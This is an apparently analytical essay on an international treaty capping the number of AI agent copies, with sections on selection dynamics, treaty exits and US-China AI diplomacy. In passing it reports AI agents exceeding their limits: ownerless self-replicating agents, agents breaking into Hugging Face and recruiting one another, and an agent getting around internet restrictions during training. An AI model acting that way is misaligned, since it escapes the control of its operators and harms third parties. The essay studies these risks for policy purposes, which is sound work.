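Suppose non-members own 5% of the chips and everyone starts by running agents on a tenth of their chips. Non-members that double their copies every year fill their chips after 3.3 years and stop at 34% of the world's copies. They can't reach half without more chips or better software. As their chips wear out, they run fewer copies.

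Better software raises this ceiling if the limit counts copies. A non-member that learns to run twice as many copies per chip doubles its fleet, while members at their quota can't add any copies. If the limit caps chips instead, members could use the same improvement, and the ratio of non-member to member copies would stay the same.

Members must also keep their control over the chip supply, which is why the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans research into new ways of making untracked chips and into more efficient AI chips. But the bans apply only to members, so a non-member with good engineers could still do the research.

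### What exactly gets selected?

The formula describes shares of copies, but people who worry about selection often fear that actors who keep the limit will die out. A state doesn't die out when its share of copies shrinks. It still has its territory and army, and it can change its policy quickly. Firms are more exposed, because a firm that keeps the limit may lose its customers to a foreign rival and go bankrupt.

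AI designs can spread independently of the states and firms that use them. If non-members run a model that a member's company has published, their share of the world's copies could rise from 5% to 50% without changing which designs are common. Hendrycks's warning about deceptive, power-seeking agents is about designs, so it applies here only if non-members also choose more ruthless agents than members do.

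Actors can lose their willingness to restrain themselves even if every state, firm and design survives. A government that sees a rival growing may replace the officials who support the limit, much as Japan's navy forced out supporters of the naval treaties. This could happen long before the 4.2 years are up, because governments look ahead. An accident in a non-member country could have the opposite effect by frightening people into supporting limits. The growth formula can't predict either change, because governments change their minds for reasons other than their share of copies.

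### What *The Theory of Strategic Evolution* proves

In *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, Vallier (2025) tries to describe selection among AI agents mathematically. The actors in his model are "lineages", which decide how many copies of each kind of agent to run and when to shut them down. Lineages compete for a fixed pool of computing capacity, which moves towards those with a higher return on compute, meaning what their agents earn per unit of capacity they use. New types of lineage rarely appear.

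In the basic version, a lineage's share grows at a rate equal to its return minus the average return. Vallier proves that a type dies out if some fixed mix of other types out-earns it in every state the population can reach. With two types and a constant gap between their returns, his equation becomes the growth formula above.

He applies the same reasoning to aligned agents, meaning agents that act as people want them to. The ratio of aligned to unaligned agents falls exponentially if alignment lowers an agent's returns, only returns count, and the reduction doesn't fade away as aligned agents become rare.

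This proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that alignment puts agents at a disadvantage, so anyone who doubts that assumption has no reason to accept the conclusion. Vallier names three exceptions. Aligned agents can survive if nobody competes for resources, if institutions make alignment advantageous, or if rules restrict how agents may change. A treaty that gives chips only to its members would be an attempt to make restraint advantageous.

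The theory is less informative about real governments because capacity in the model automatically follows returns, whereas a government can refuse to sell chips to a profitable rival or subsidise an unprofitable firm at home. Vallier asks whether one country that lets AI systems modify themselves without restriction would destabilise the others. He conjectures that global stability requires the major countries to coordinate their limits on self-modification, but he doesn't prove it.

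He also has not tested the theory against data, though he lists predictions that others could test, such as that AI providers' market shares follow return on compute more closely than peak ability. He used proof-checking software on the core theorems and reports that it fully verified two of his seven main laws, while the other five rely on standard results that the software took as given. The software can check the logic but not whether firms behave as the axioms require.

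In a side argument, Vallier claims that cooperative AI lineages can spread if they are closely enough related, a version of a rule from biology. The argument fails because his equations give cooperative and selfish types the same benefit and subtract a penalty only from the cooperative type. Under those equations, cooperation always loses, however closely the lineages are related.

### One country holds back alone

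A country might restrain itself even if its rival doesn't. Gan simulates a leading country that does this while a follower six months behind races at full speed. The rules in the simulation apply to AI research, not to copies, and the numbers describe an illustrative scenario. The middle column gives the numbers if the first country to reach the final level of AI can end the danger from the other's programme, and the right-hand column gives them if it can't.

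| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both programmes run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Caps its own monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Lets research use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| Puts 5% of computing into research and 25% into safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
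| Pauses for 12 months and gives all computing to customers | 71% | 96% |

The monthly cap raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. It would still look sensible to a regulator who ignores the follower, because it lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%. But the cap slows the leader most near the end, when its systems are most capable and most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

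The rule in the fourth row, which Gan calls a compute floor, fixes the shares of computing from the start and so spreads the delay over the whole period. A leader at full speed puts 50% of its computing into research and 5% into safety. Raising only the safety share, to 25%, lowers the risk to 57%, as does cutting only the research share, to 2.5%. The floor lowers the risk further than either change alone because it combines slower research with much more safety work.

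Most of these gains depend on the winner being able to end the danger from the other programme. If it can't, the chance of catastrophe is still 86% with the floor and 94% with even the best 12-month pause.

By analogy, a country that limits its own copies should be careful about when the limit takes effect. A limit that tightens as agents become more capable would hold the country back most when its rival was closest. Keeping the limit steady from the start, and using some of the spare chips for safety research, would be closer to the floor. Nobody appears to have run Gan's comparison for copies, so it is only a guess which form would be safer.

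### Copies that move abroad

A limit that only some countries adopt can also push activity into the others. Economists call this leakage, a term they use mainly when discussing climate policy. If countries with the limit cut 10 million copies and the others add 4 million in response, the leakage rate is 40%.

AI work can move abroad quickly because a customer can send a task to a foreign data centre in less than a second. Chips may move too, because if members allow agents on only a tenth of their chips, some owners will want to sell or rent out the rest abroad. In the table of chip shares above, when non-members' share of the world's chips rises from 5% to 10%, their eventual share of copies rises from 34% to 53%. Members would therefore have to restrict chip exports and foreign rentals as well as their own copies.

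Trade policy shows how businesses get around such rules. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, reports that China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024. Total imports kept rising, because firms bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead. The essay argues that AI is still easier to govern, because perhaps two dozen organisations in the United States and China hold the most advanced chips and models. It predicts that governing AI will get harder as AI companies build up customers and partners abroad.

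A member can reduce leakage by applying its rules to everyone who sells to its residents, wherever the computers are. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), some lawyers read parts of the EU's AI Act as an attempt to stop developers from escaping the law by moving themselves or their systems. A copy limit could similarly ban members' companies from buying the work of unrestricted foreign agents. That would hurt a foreign company that needs customers, but not a foreign government that uses its copies for its own research.

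### Why a treaty might attract few members

The economist Scott Barrett studied a related problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No world government can force countries to join a treaty, so each must find membership worthwhile given what the others do. Barrett found that a treaty can keep many members mainly when it achieves little more than those countries would achieve without it.

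Suppose each of ten countries loses 1 by accepting a copy limit, and each country that accepts gives all ten, including itself, a safety benefit of 0.3. If all ten join, each gains 3 − 1 = 2. But a country that joins alone has a net loss of 0.7, and three that join together lose 0.1 each. Four gain 0.2 each. If one of the four left, the other three would give up the limit and the leaver would lose its 0.2 gain, so all four stay. A fifth country would gain 0.5 by joining but 1.2 by staying out. Only four countries therefore join, and the ten together gain 8 instead of the 20 they would gain if all joined.

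Firms and states outside a copy limit may be even harder to attract, because staying out also gives them power over the members. But if two states owned most of the chips, each would provide a large share of the safety benefit by limiting its own copying, so they might do so without waiting for the rest.

A treaty can change these incentives by taking effect only after enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could not take effect until at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. It also banned trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, so outsiders lost access to most of the market.

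William Nordhaus developed the idea of penalising outsiders in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In his economic model, coalitions without penalties are stable only if they cut emissions very little. Small tariffs on all imports from outsiders can hold together a large coalition that cuts emissions much more. But members become harder to keep as the carbon price they must impose rises. A strict copy limit would likewise need heavier penalties than a loose one.

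The hardest part of such a club is starting it. Suppose free copying is worth 3% of a country's income, and tariffs would cost it 5% if all its trading partners were members. The country would join only once members accounted for more than 60% of its trade. Until then, the first members bear the cost of the limit and have little power to punish countries that stay out.

Access to chips could be a stronger reward than access to markets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the states that control advanced chips agree to sell them only to countries that regulate powerful AI. Only a small group would have to take part actively, and the chips would give other states a reason to join. Adding a copy limit, which the paper does not propose, would make the offer less attractive. For example, a country with a million chips could run agents on all of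 them if it stayed out. If members could use only a tenth of their chips for agents, it would need 10 million chips to run the same number of copies after joining.

Refusing to sell chips also encourages outsiders to smuggle them, build their own, or find methods that need fewer. The proposal acknowledges these risks and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent restrictions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that some countries already see proposals to govern computing as "AI protectionism" and a means of American dominance. Countries with hardly any AI chips would have little say in such a club, though its rules would affect them.

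### Which countries would have to join?

A handful of governments could stop most actors that don't accept the limit from adding computing power. The few companies that dominate the chip supply chain are mainly in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States. If these four governments acted together, a country without its own chip industry could buy few new chips except from smugglers.

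China is the main exception. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and it makes some chips itself. If members ran agents on only 10% of their chips, China could run more than half of the world's copies. To keep China's share below a quarter, members would have to allow agents on at least a third of their chips. A coalition without China could therefore keep a loose limit but probably not a strict one.

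If China joined and the remaining outsiders had only 1% of the chips, a 10% limit would leave those outsiders with about 9% of the copies. A strict limit would therefore need the United States, China and the countries that supply the chip industry, plus any other country with more than a few percent of the world's chips. That is fewer countries than most treaties have, but it includes the two main rivals.

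Members can't rely on having much better models than outsiders. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. So a non-member that trains no models could soon run AI close to the frontier on whatever chips it has. Estimates of the lag vary, but even a year would be short compared with the life of a treaty.

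This makes it harder to keep a lead through secrecy. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's algorithms lets the leader pause for 15.2 months instead of 12 and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 29% to 18%. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, a stand-in for hardware restrictions, allows a 13.5-month pause and reduces the chance to 24%. Gan doesn't estimate how hard either would be. Slowing the spread of algorithms would be very hard while companies publish strong models. Many of those companies are Chinese, which gives members another reason to want China in the treaty.

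### Agents without an owner

Some copies might have no owner who could accept the limit. An agent could copy itself onto computers without their owners' consent, and these copies could keep running after the person who launched the first one had lost control. No treaty would bind such agents. Sanctions and fines wouldn't deter them either, because no state or company would be running them.

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that agents might spread without copying an AI model. An agent built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, differs from others only by about 50 kilobytes of text files and runs on a model hosted elsewhere. Those files are far easier to copy than a large model, but the agent then depends on outside services that can cut it off. The post compares the danger to that of computer viruses, which are costly and hard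 to eradicate, and calls it unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

The evolutionary argument for a copy limit is strongest here, because no developer would be choosing which versions to keep. Even Boudry and Friederich considered such feral AI a grave danger.

Even ownerless agents grow in number only if they add copies faster than they lose them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) describe this with a simple model in *Ecology of AI Agents*. In each period, every agent tries to add copies and succeeds with probability *q*. Each success adds κ copies on average, and a fraction μ of the population shuts down or loses access to its computer. The population grows if κ*q* is greater than μ. For example, if each success adds two copies and a tenth of the population disappears in every period, the population grows only if agents succeed more than 5% of the time.

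Cooperation can create a tipping point. Suppose 100 agents working together succeed 4% of the time, while 1,000 succeed 6%. The smaller group dies out and the larger one grows, even though each agent is equally capable. A safety test on a small group could therefore miss the danger. Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing gradually larger groups in controlled conditions. Their model, which they call a toy theory, assumes that agents never run short of computers and that larger groups are no easier to find.

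The evidence that agents can already replicate on their own is mixed and somewhat old. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. Only two dealt with autonomous replication, and their results conflicted, so the review rates the evidence as "speculative". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows tests in which two models from the same period did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at other tasks that replication requires. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), published in June, states that agents could not yet replicate fully on their own with publicly available techniques, but it relies on a 2025 source for this.

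OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month later, and hundreds of agents joined the attack. Crawley and Tanaka count recruiting agents that are already running as a form of population growth. But these agents were running on OpenAI's computers, and the company could shut them down, so the incident is better evidence that agents can recruit one another than that they can survive without an owner.

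A treaty can bind the companies that ownerless agents depend on, even though it can't bind the agents themselves. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosting companies, model providers and payment services plan how to detect and block such agents. Countries that reject a copy limit might still agree to require these plans, because the agents would be using computers there too. Shutting the agents down once may not be enough. In 2021, authorities from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a large network of infected computers, but it was spreading again within a year.

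## Why do limits weaken as the reward for breaking them grows?

A state that joins a copy limit may later stop wanting it, and can escape it without cheating. It can give notice and leave legally, as Japan left the naval treaty. It can prepare to leave while still keeping the limit, as Japan did with its cruisers. Or it can remain a member while exemptions, new definitions and lax enforcement erode the limit. All three options become more attractive as copies grow more productive, because members then give up more output by keeping the limit.

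### When the cost of staying doubles every year

Suppose a limit is worth $200 billion a year to a state, because it makes a disaster less likely and holds back the state's rivals. In the first year, the state gives up $25 billion of output to keep the limit. If that loss doubles every year, it reaches $200 billion after three years, and from then on the state would be better off abandoning the limit. If the limit were worth twice as much, the state would keep it only one year longer.

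The danger of copying may grow along with the reward, since more capable copies can do more damage. If the value of the limit grew as fast as the gains a state gives up by keeping it, the state would never want to leave. A limit therefore weakens only if the gains from copying grow faster than the fear of it. Governments may notice the gains first, because companies report their profits every quarter and nobody can measure the disasters a limit has prevented.

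In Gan's example, a state gains by leaving openly only if it has a high enough chance of winning before its rivals catch up. As calculated earlier, that chance has to be at least 68% if winning is worth 3.2, but only 17% if it is worth 10.

Hedging raises that chance. A state could build data centres and write software in advance, and it could rehearse the switch on a small scale without breaking the limit. If these preparations add ten percentage points, they are worth 0.22 to a state about to leave for the smaller prize, and 0.9 if the prize is 10.

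A cautious state would prepare in the same way, in case its rival left the agreement first. Suppose state A cuts the time it needs to launch extra copies from six months to a week and calls this insurance. State B then raises its estimate of A's chance of winning a sudden race from 10% to 20%, which is above the 17% at which leaving becomes worthwhile. B has a reason to prepare too, or to leave before A does, even if A never intended to leave.

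Limits often start to erode when people who don't want to end them seek exemptions. A hospital chain might gain $10 million a year from an exemption that would cost $15 million to lobby for. Once copies are twice as productive, the exemption is worth $20 million a year, so the chain hires lobbyists. Exemptions that may look harmless individually can add up. If the limit allows agents on 10% of a country's chips, five exemptions of 2% each double the number of copies.

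### How states have left arms treaties

Since 2001, several states have left arms treaties by giving six months' notice, and one major nuclear treaty has run out.

| Treaty | Who left | Notice given | Took effect | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | United States | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Threat of missiles from terrorists and hostile smaller states |
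| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | United States | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned missile |
| Landmine ban | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Military threat from Russia |
| Landmine ban | Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | The same |
| Landmine ban | Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | The same |
| New START | Nobody, it expired | None | 5 February 2026 | The treaty allowed no further extension |

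The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to attack first. The treaty began to weaken long before it ended. In 1985, the Reagan administration claimed that a broader reading would let it test defences in space, but said it would keep to the stricter reading for the time being.

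By 2001, interceptors had hit their targets in several tests, and North Korea had test-fired a long-range rocket. Leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had become more useful to the United States, and Russia was too weak to impose serious consequences. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. In 2018, President Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past American defences and blamed the American exit for them. The United States had described those defences as protection against smaller countries, but Russia prepared for the possibility that they would one day stop its own missiles.

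The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States justified leaving the treaty by accusing Russia of secretly breaking it, which Russia denied, but American officials also pointed to China, a non-member that had built many such missiles. The Pentagon had begun research on a missile of the banned type in late 2017, which the treaty allowed as long as it didn't test one. The Pentagon first tested one 16 days after the treaty ended.

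New START capped American and Russian deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of American support for Ukraine, but promised to keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. When the treaty expired, President Donald Trump called for a new one instead. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

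A promise like that is fragile because neither side can inspect the other and both have warheads in storage. The Federation of American Scientists has estimated that each country could roughly double its deployed arsenal by loading stored warheads onto the missiles and bombers it already has. Loading the missiles would take months or years, far longer than starting copies on idle chips, so if a copy limit expired, there would be much less time to negotiate another.

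The landmine ban is the clearest case of members leaving because a forbidden weapon became more valuable to them. Five states, all bordering Russia, left after Russia, which never joined the ban, invaded Ukraine. But Norway also borders Russia and stayed, as did about 160 other countries, most of which had little new use for mines. A limit on copying AI agents might lose members more widely, because cheap and capable workers are useful almost everywhere.

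### How often do states use exit clauses?

States occasionally leave treaties. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), counted about 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945, which is few compared with the number of times states had joined one. Some withdrawals were routine, such as when a state replaced an old labour convention with a newer version. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often states abandon limits on their most important weapons.

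Most treaties let their members leave. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos reports in *The Continent of International Law* (2016) that the majority of a random sample of 234 agreements had withdrawal clauses. The option to leave makes governments more willing to join, and a notice period before withdrawal gives the other members time to bargain or prepare.

North Korea showed how a state can use up a notice period in advance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect, during talks with the United States. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving with immediate effect, arguing that only one day of the original notice remained. It tested a nuclear device in 2006. An agreement to limit copying should therefore require a member that suspends its notice to restart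 the full period if it later decides to leave.

The landmine ban has a stricter exit clause, meant to bind members when they are most tempted to leave. Under it, a withdrawal can't take effect while the departing state is at war. But the clause didn't stop Ukraine, which was at war, from announcing in July 2025 that it was suspending the ban, even though the treaty has no provision for suspension.

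### What AI companies did with their own limits

AI companies can change their own limits more easily than states can leave a treaty. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No rival had agreed to the old pledge, and Anthropic did not have to give notice to anyone who relied on it.

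Both Anthropic and OpenAI did stop some work later that year. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank Center for American Progress, says that both companies disclosed in July that their models had hacked outsiders, then paused training on new models and largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe in more detail what each company stopped.

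| Company | What it paused | What ended the pause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks | The company judged its new safeguards sufficient |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | The company restarted it on 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests and riskier kinds of training, the latter for several weeks | The company strengthened its safeguards |
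| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Unclear |

All four pauses were unilateral. The one in September came closest to a copy limit, because a model that can't use tools can't do much as an agent. OpenAI began it after an agent got around internet restrictions during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards, but it doesn't appear to have announced that training has resumed.

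A company that restarts after fixing a problem may not be doing so because the reward tempted it. These pauses show that a serious incident can make a company give up some output for weeks, but they are poor evidence about a limit that lasts for years, because each company decided for itself what to stop and when the danger had passed.

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the American government to support international efforts to slow automated AI development. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but that the letter didn't say how a slowdown would work. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed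 only to bringing in the evaluators.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The two companies that made promises committed to the part of the proposal that reduces their output least. Neither promised to slow down while its rivals kept going, which is consistent with Anthropic's decision in February.

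Governments use the same reasoning about each other. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress thinks his statement might leave room for a joint pause if China were willing, but admits the United States might refuse even then. Neither government appears to have made the other a concrete offer.

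### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue, and its first session took place in September as part of their trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The two presidents then agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

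On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an understanding that AI should not take major military action without a human. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government included this in a written statement.

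The understanding between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI could erode without either side breaking it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained which operations count as "major", how much a human must do, or how anyone would check. If AI made an armed force faster, its commanders would have a reason to classify few operations as major and to accept minimal human involvement as sufficient.

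The two countries are also hedging against each other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy while it tried to develop its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said American labs had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Each restriction gives China another reason to make its own chips, and progress on those chips gives the United States a reason to restrict more. If the two countries later agreed on a copy limit, China would depend less on the suppliers who might enforce it.

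Existing American controls already have exemptions. The Trump administration restricts the release of some American models under rules it hasn't published. After American technology companies objected, it exempted Chinese models that anyone can download, the Center for American Progress reports. Chinese state television argued that the United States must first show that any rules bind its own companies. Both sides already have a complaint about unequal treatment, though they haven't yet agreed on any limit.

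Enforcement can also weaken because officials in the same government disagree. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for not blacklisting Megaspeed, the cloud company whose missing Nvidia chips feature in Epoch AI's smuggling estimates. The Treasury and the National Security Council then directed and wrote November's chip rule, though the Commerce Department issued it.

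Trump's position is unclear. Mint relays a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both want AI regulations. But at the summit in Shenzhen he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next session of the US-China AI dialogue. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by Gilad Abiri published three days earlier, proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. As of early December, neither government appears to have published an account of the session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The public agenda consists of warnings, testing and human control, and nothing published so far suggests it includes a cap on copies.

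### Deals that break down in war games

One supporter of Plan A says he and his colleagues have run several war games of similar deals, and that the deals often broke down. In a war game, people play governments and companies and decide how to respond as a scenario develops. War games can help find ways a treaty might fail, but they provide little evidence of how likely each one is. The supporter doesn't give the number of games, the rules or the share of deals that failed. Players may also take more risks than real leaders would, because nobody suffers if their country loses.

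He concludes that a shorter deal is safer, since governments and companies have more chances to pull out over 30 years than over ten. If members had a 5% chance of abandoning a deal each year, it would have a 40% chance of failing within ten years and 79% within 30. This is a reason to finish safety research quickly, which Plan A is meant to do by letting more capable AI help with it. A critic who prefers a full shutdown thinks AI good enough for the hardest safety research would already be too dangerous. If the critic is right, a shorter deal might end before anybody had made advanced AI safe.

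### Should the limit change as copies improve?

Short renewable terms would let members change a limit before they want to leave it. In the example at the start of this section, the state wants to leave after three years. A five-year treaty would bind it for two more years, during which it might cheat or prepare to leave. With one-year terms, members could revise the limit at least twice before the state wanted to leave.

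A limit can also lapse each time it comes up for renewal. If members have a 90% chance of agreeing each time, the limit has only a 59% chance of surviving five renewals. A treaty could reduce this risk by continuing automatically unless a member objects. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead agreed to it for 25 years and then extended it indefinitely in 1995. Koremenos argued in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) that such a trial period lets states learn who gains from an agreement before they commit permanently.

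The United States and China have kept their tariff truce going through temporary extensions, the first for 90 days in August 2025. AsiaOne reported in November 2026 that the truce's future would probably depend on the meeting in Miami. So rivals can keep renewing an agreement they don't fully trust. But a government can reverse a tariff increase, while a few months without a copy limit might give one side a lasting advantage.

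Members could also agree on a formula that adjusts the limit without new talks, but it would be hard to decide what the formula should hold constant. Suppose a country's chips could produce 100 units of work a year if they all ran agents, and the limit allows 10, so the country gives up 90. If copies become twice as productive every year, negotiators can hold either the permitted work or the loss constant, but not both.

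| Year | Possible work | Loss if the limit stays at 10 | Limit that keeps the loss at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 190 | 110 |
| 2 | 400 | 390 | 310 |
| 3 | 800 | 790 | 710 |

To keep the temptation to break the limit from growing, members would have to allow 71 times as much work after three years. That is 89% of what the chips could do, so the limit would hardly restrain anyone. To keep the amount of work constant, they would have to accept a loss almost nine times as large as the original. Members could avoid some arguments by using a formula, but they would still face this conflict.

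A more workable formula might raise the limit only when the results of inspections or safety tests meet a standard that members agreed on in advance. Owners who want a higher limit shouldn't run those tests themselves. Members would still have to trust somebody's judgement when a new kind of model didn't fit the standard. For that reason, some supporters of a shutdown would rather leave such decisions to an international body than settle them now.

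### Making it slower to leave

A long notice period gives other states time to prepare, but it can also make states give notice earlier. The state in the first example expects to want to leave after three years. If the treaty requires two years' notice, it has to give notice after one, when the limit costs it only $50 billion a year and is still worth $200 billion. Its rivals would then start preparing for a race two years before the state wanted to leave. It could withdraw its notice if the danger grew, but by then the others might have given notice too.

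The notice period would also have to restrict what the chips can do, or a departing state could spend it preparing to launch all its copies as soon as it ends. Inspections would have to continue throughout, and chips that need regular licences should lose their restrictions in stages. If a country limited to using 10% of its chips could add ten percentage points a month, it would need nine months to use them all, and its rivals could expand at the same pace.

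Sharing the gains from a limit could keep a member from leaving. Suppose the limit is worth $200 billion a year to each of two countries, but costs one of them $250 billion and the other $100 billion. The first would leave, even though the two countries together gain $400 billion and lose only $350 billion. If the second paid the first between $50 billion and $100 billion a year, both would do better by staying. If their combined losses exceeded $400 billion, no payment between them could keep both countries in.

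Payments might also be politically impossible if the richer country needed to be paid. The rivals could more easily share research than pay each other. The Center for American Progress proposes that both countries publish their work on keeping AI under control, because neither gains a lasting advantage by hiding it. That would make cooperation more valuable, though a country that left the limit could keep using what it had already learned.

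Rules on reserve capacity would limit hedging directly. Members could cap the number of spare chips as well as the number that run agents, so that no member could more than, say, triple its copies overnight. They could also keep their reserves roughly equal, so that a member that suddenly left would not gain much of a head start and the others could still respond. Inspectors can count spare chips at declared sites, but they would have far more trouble finding the software for running agents on those chips, because a small team could write and test it within the limit.
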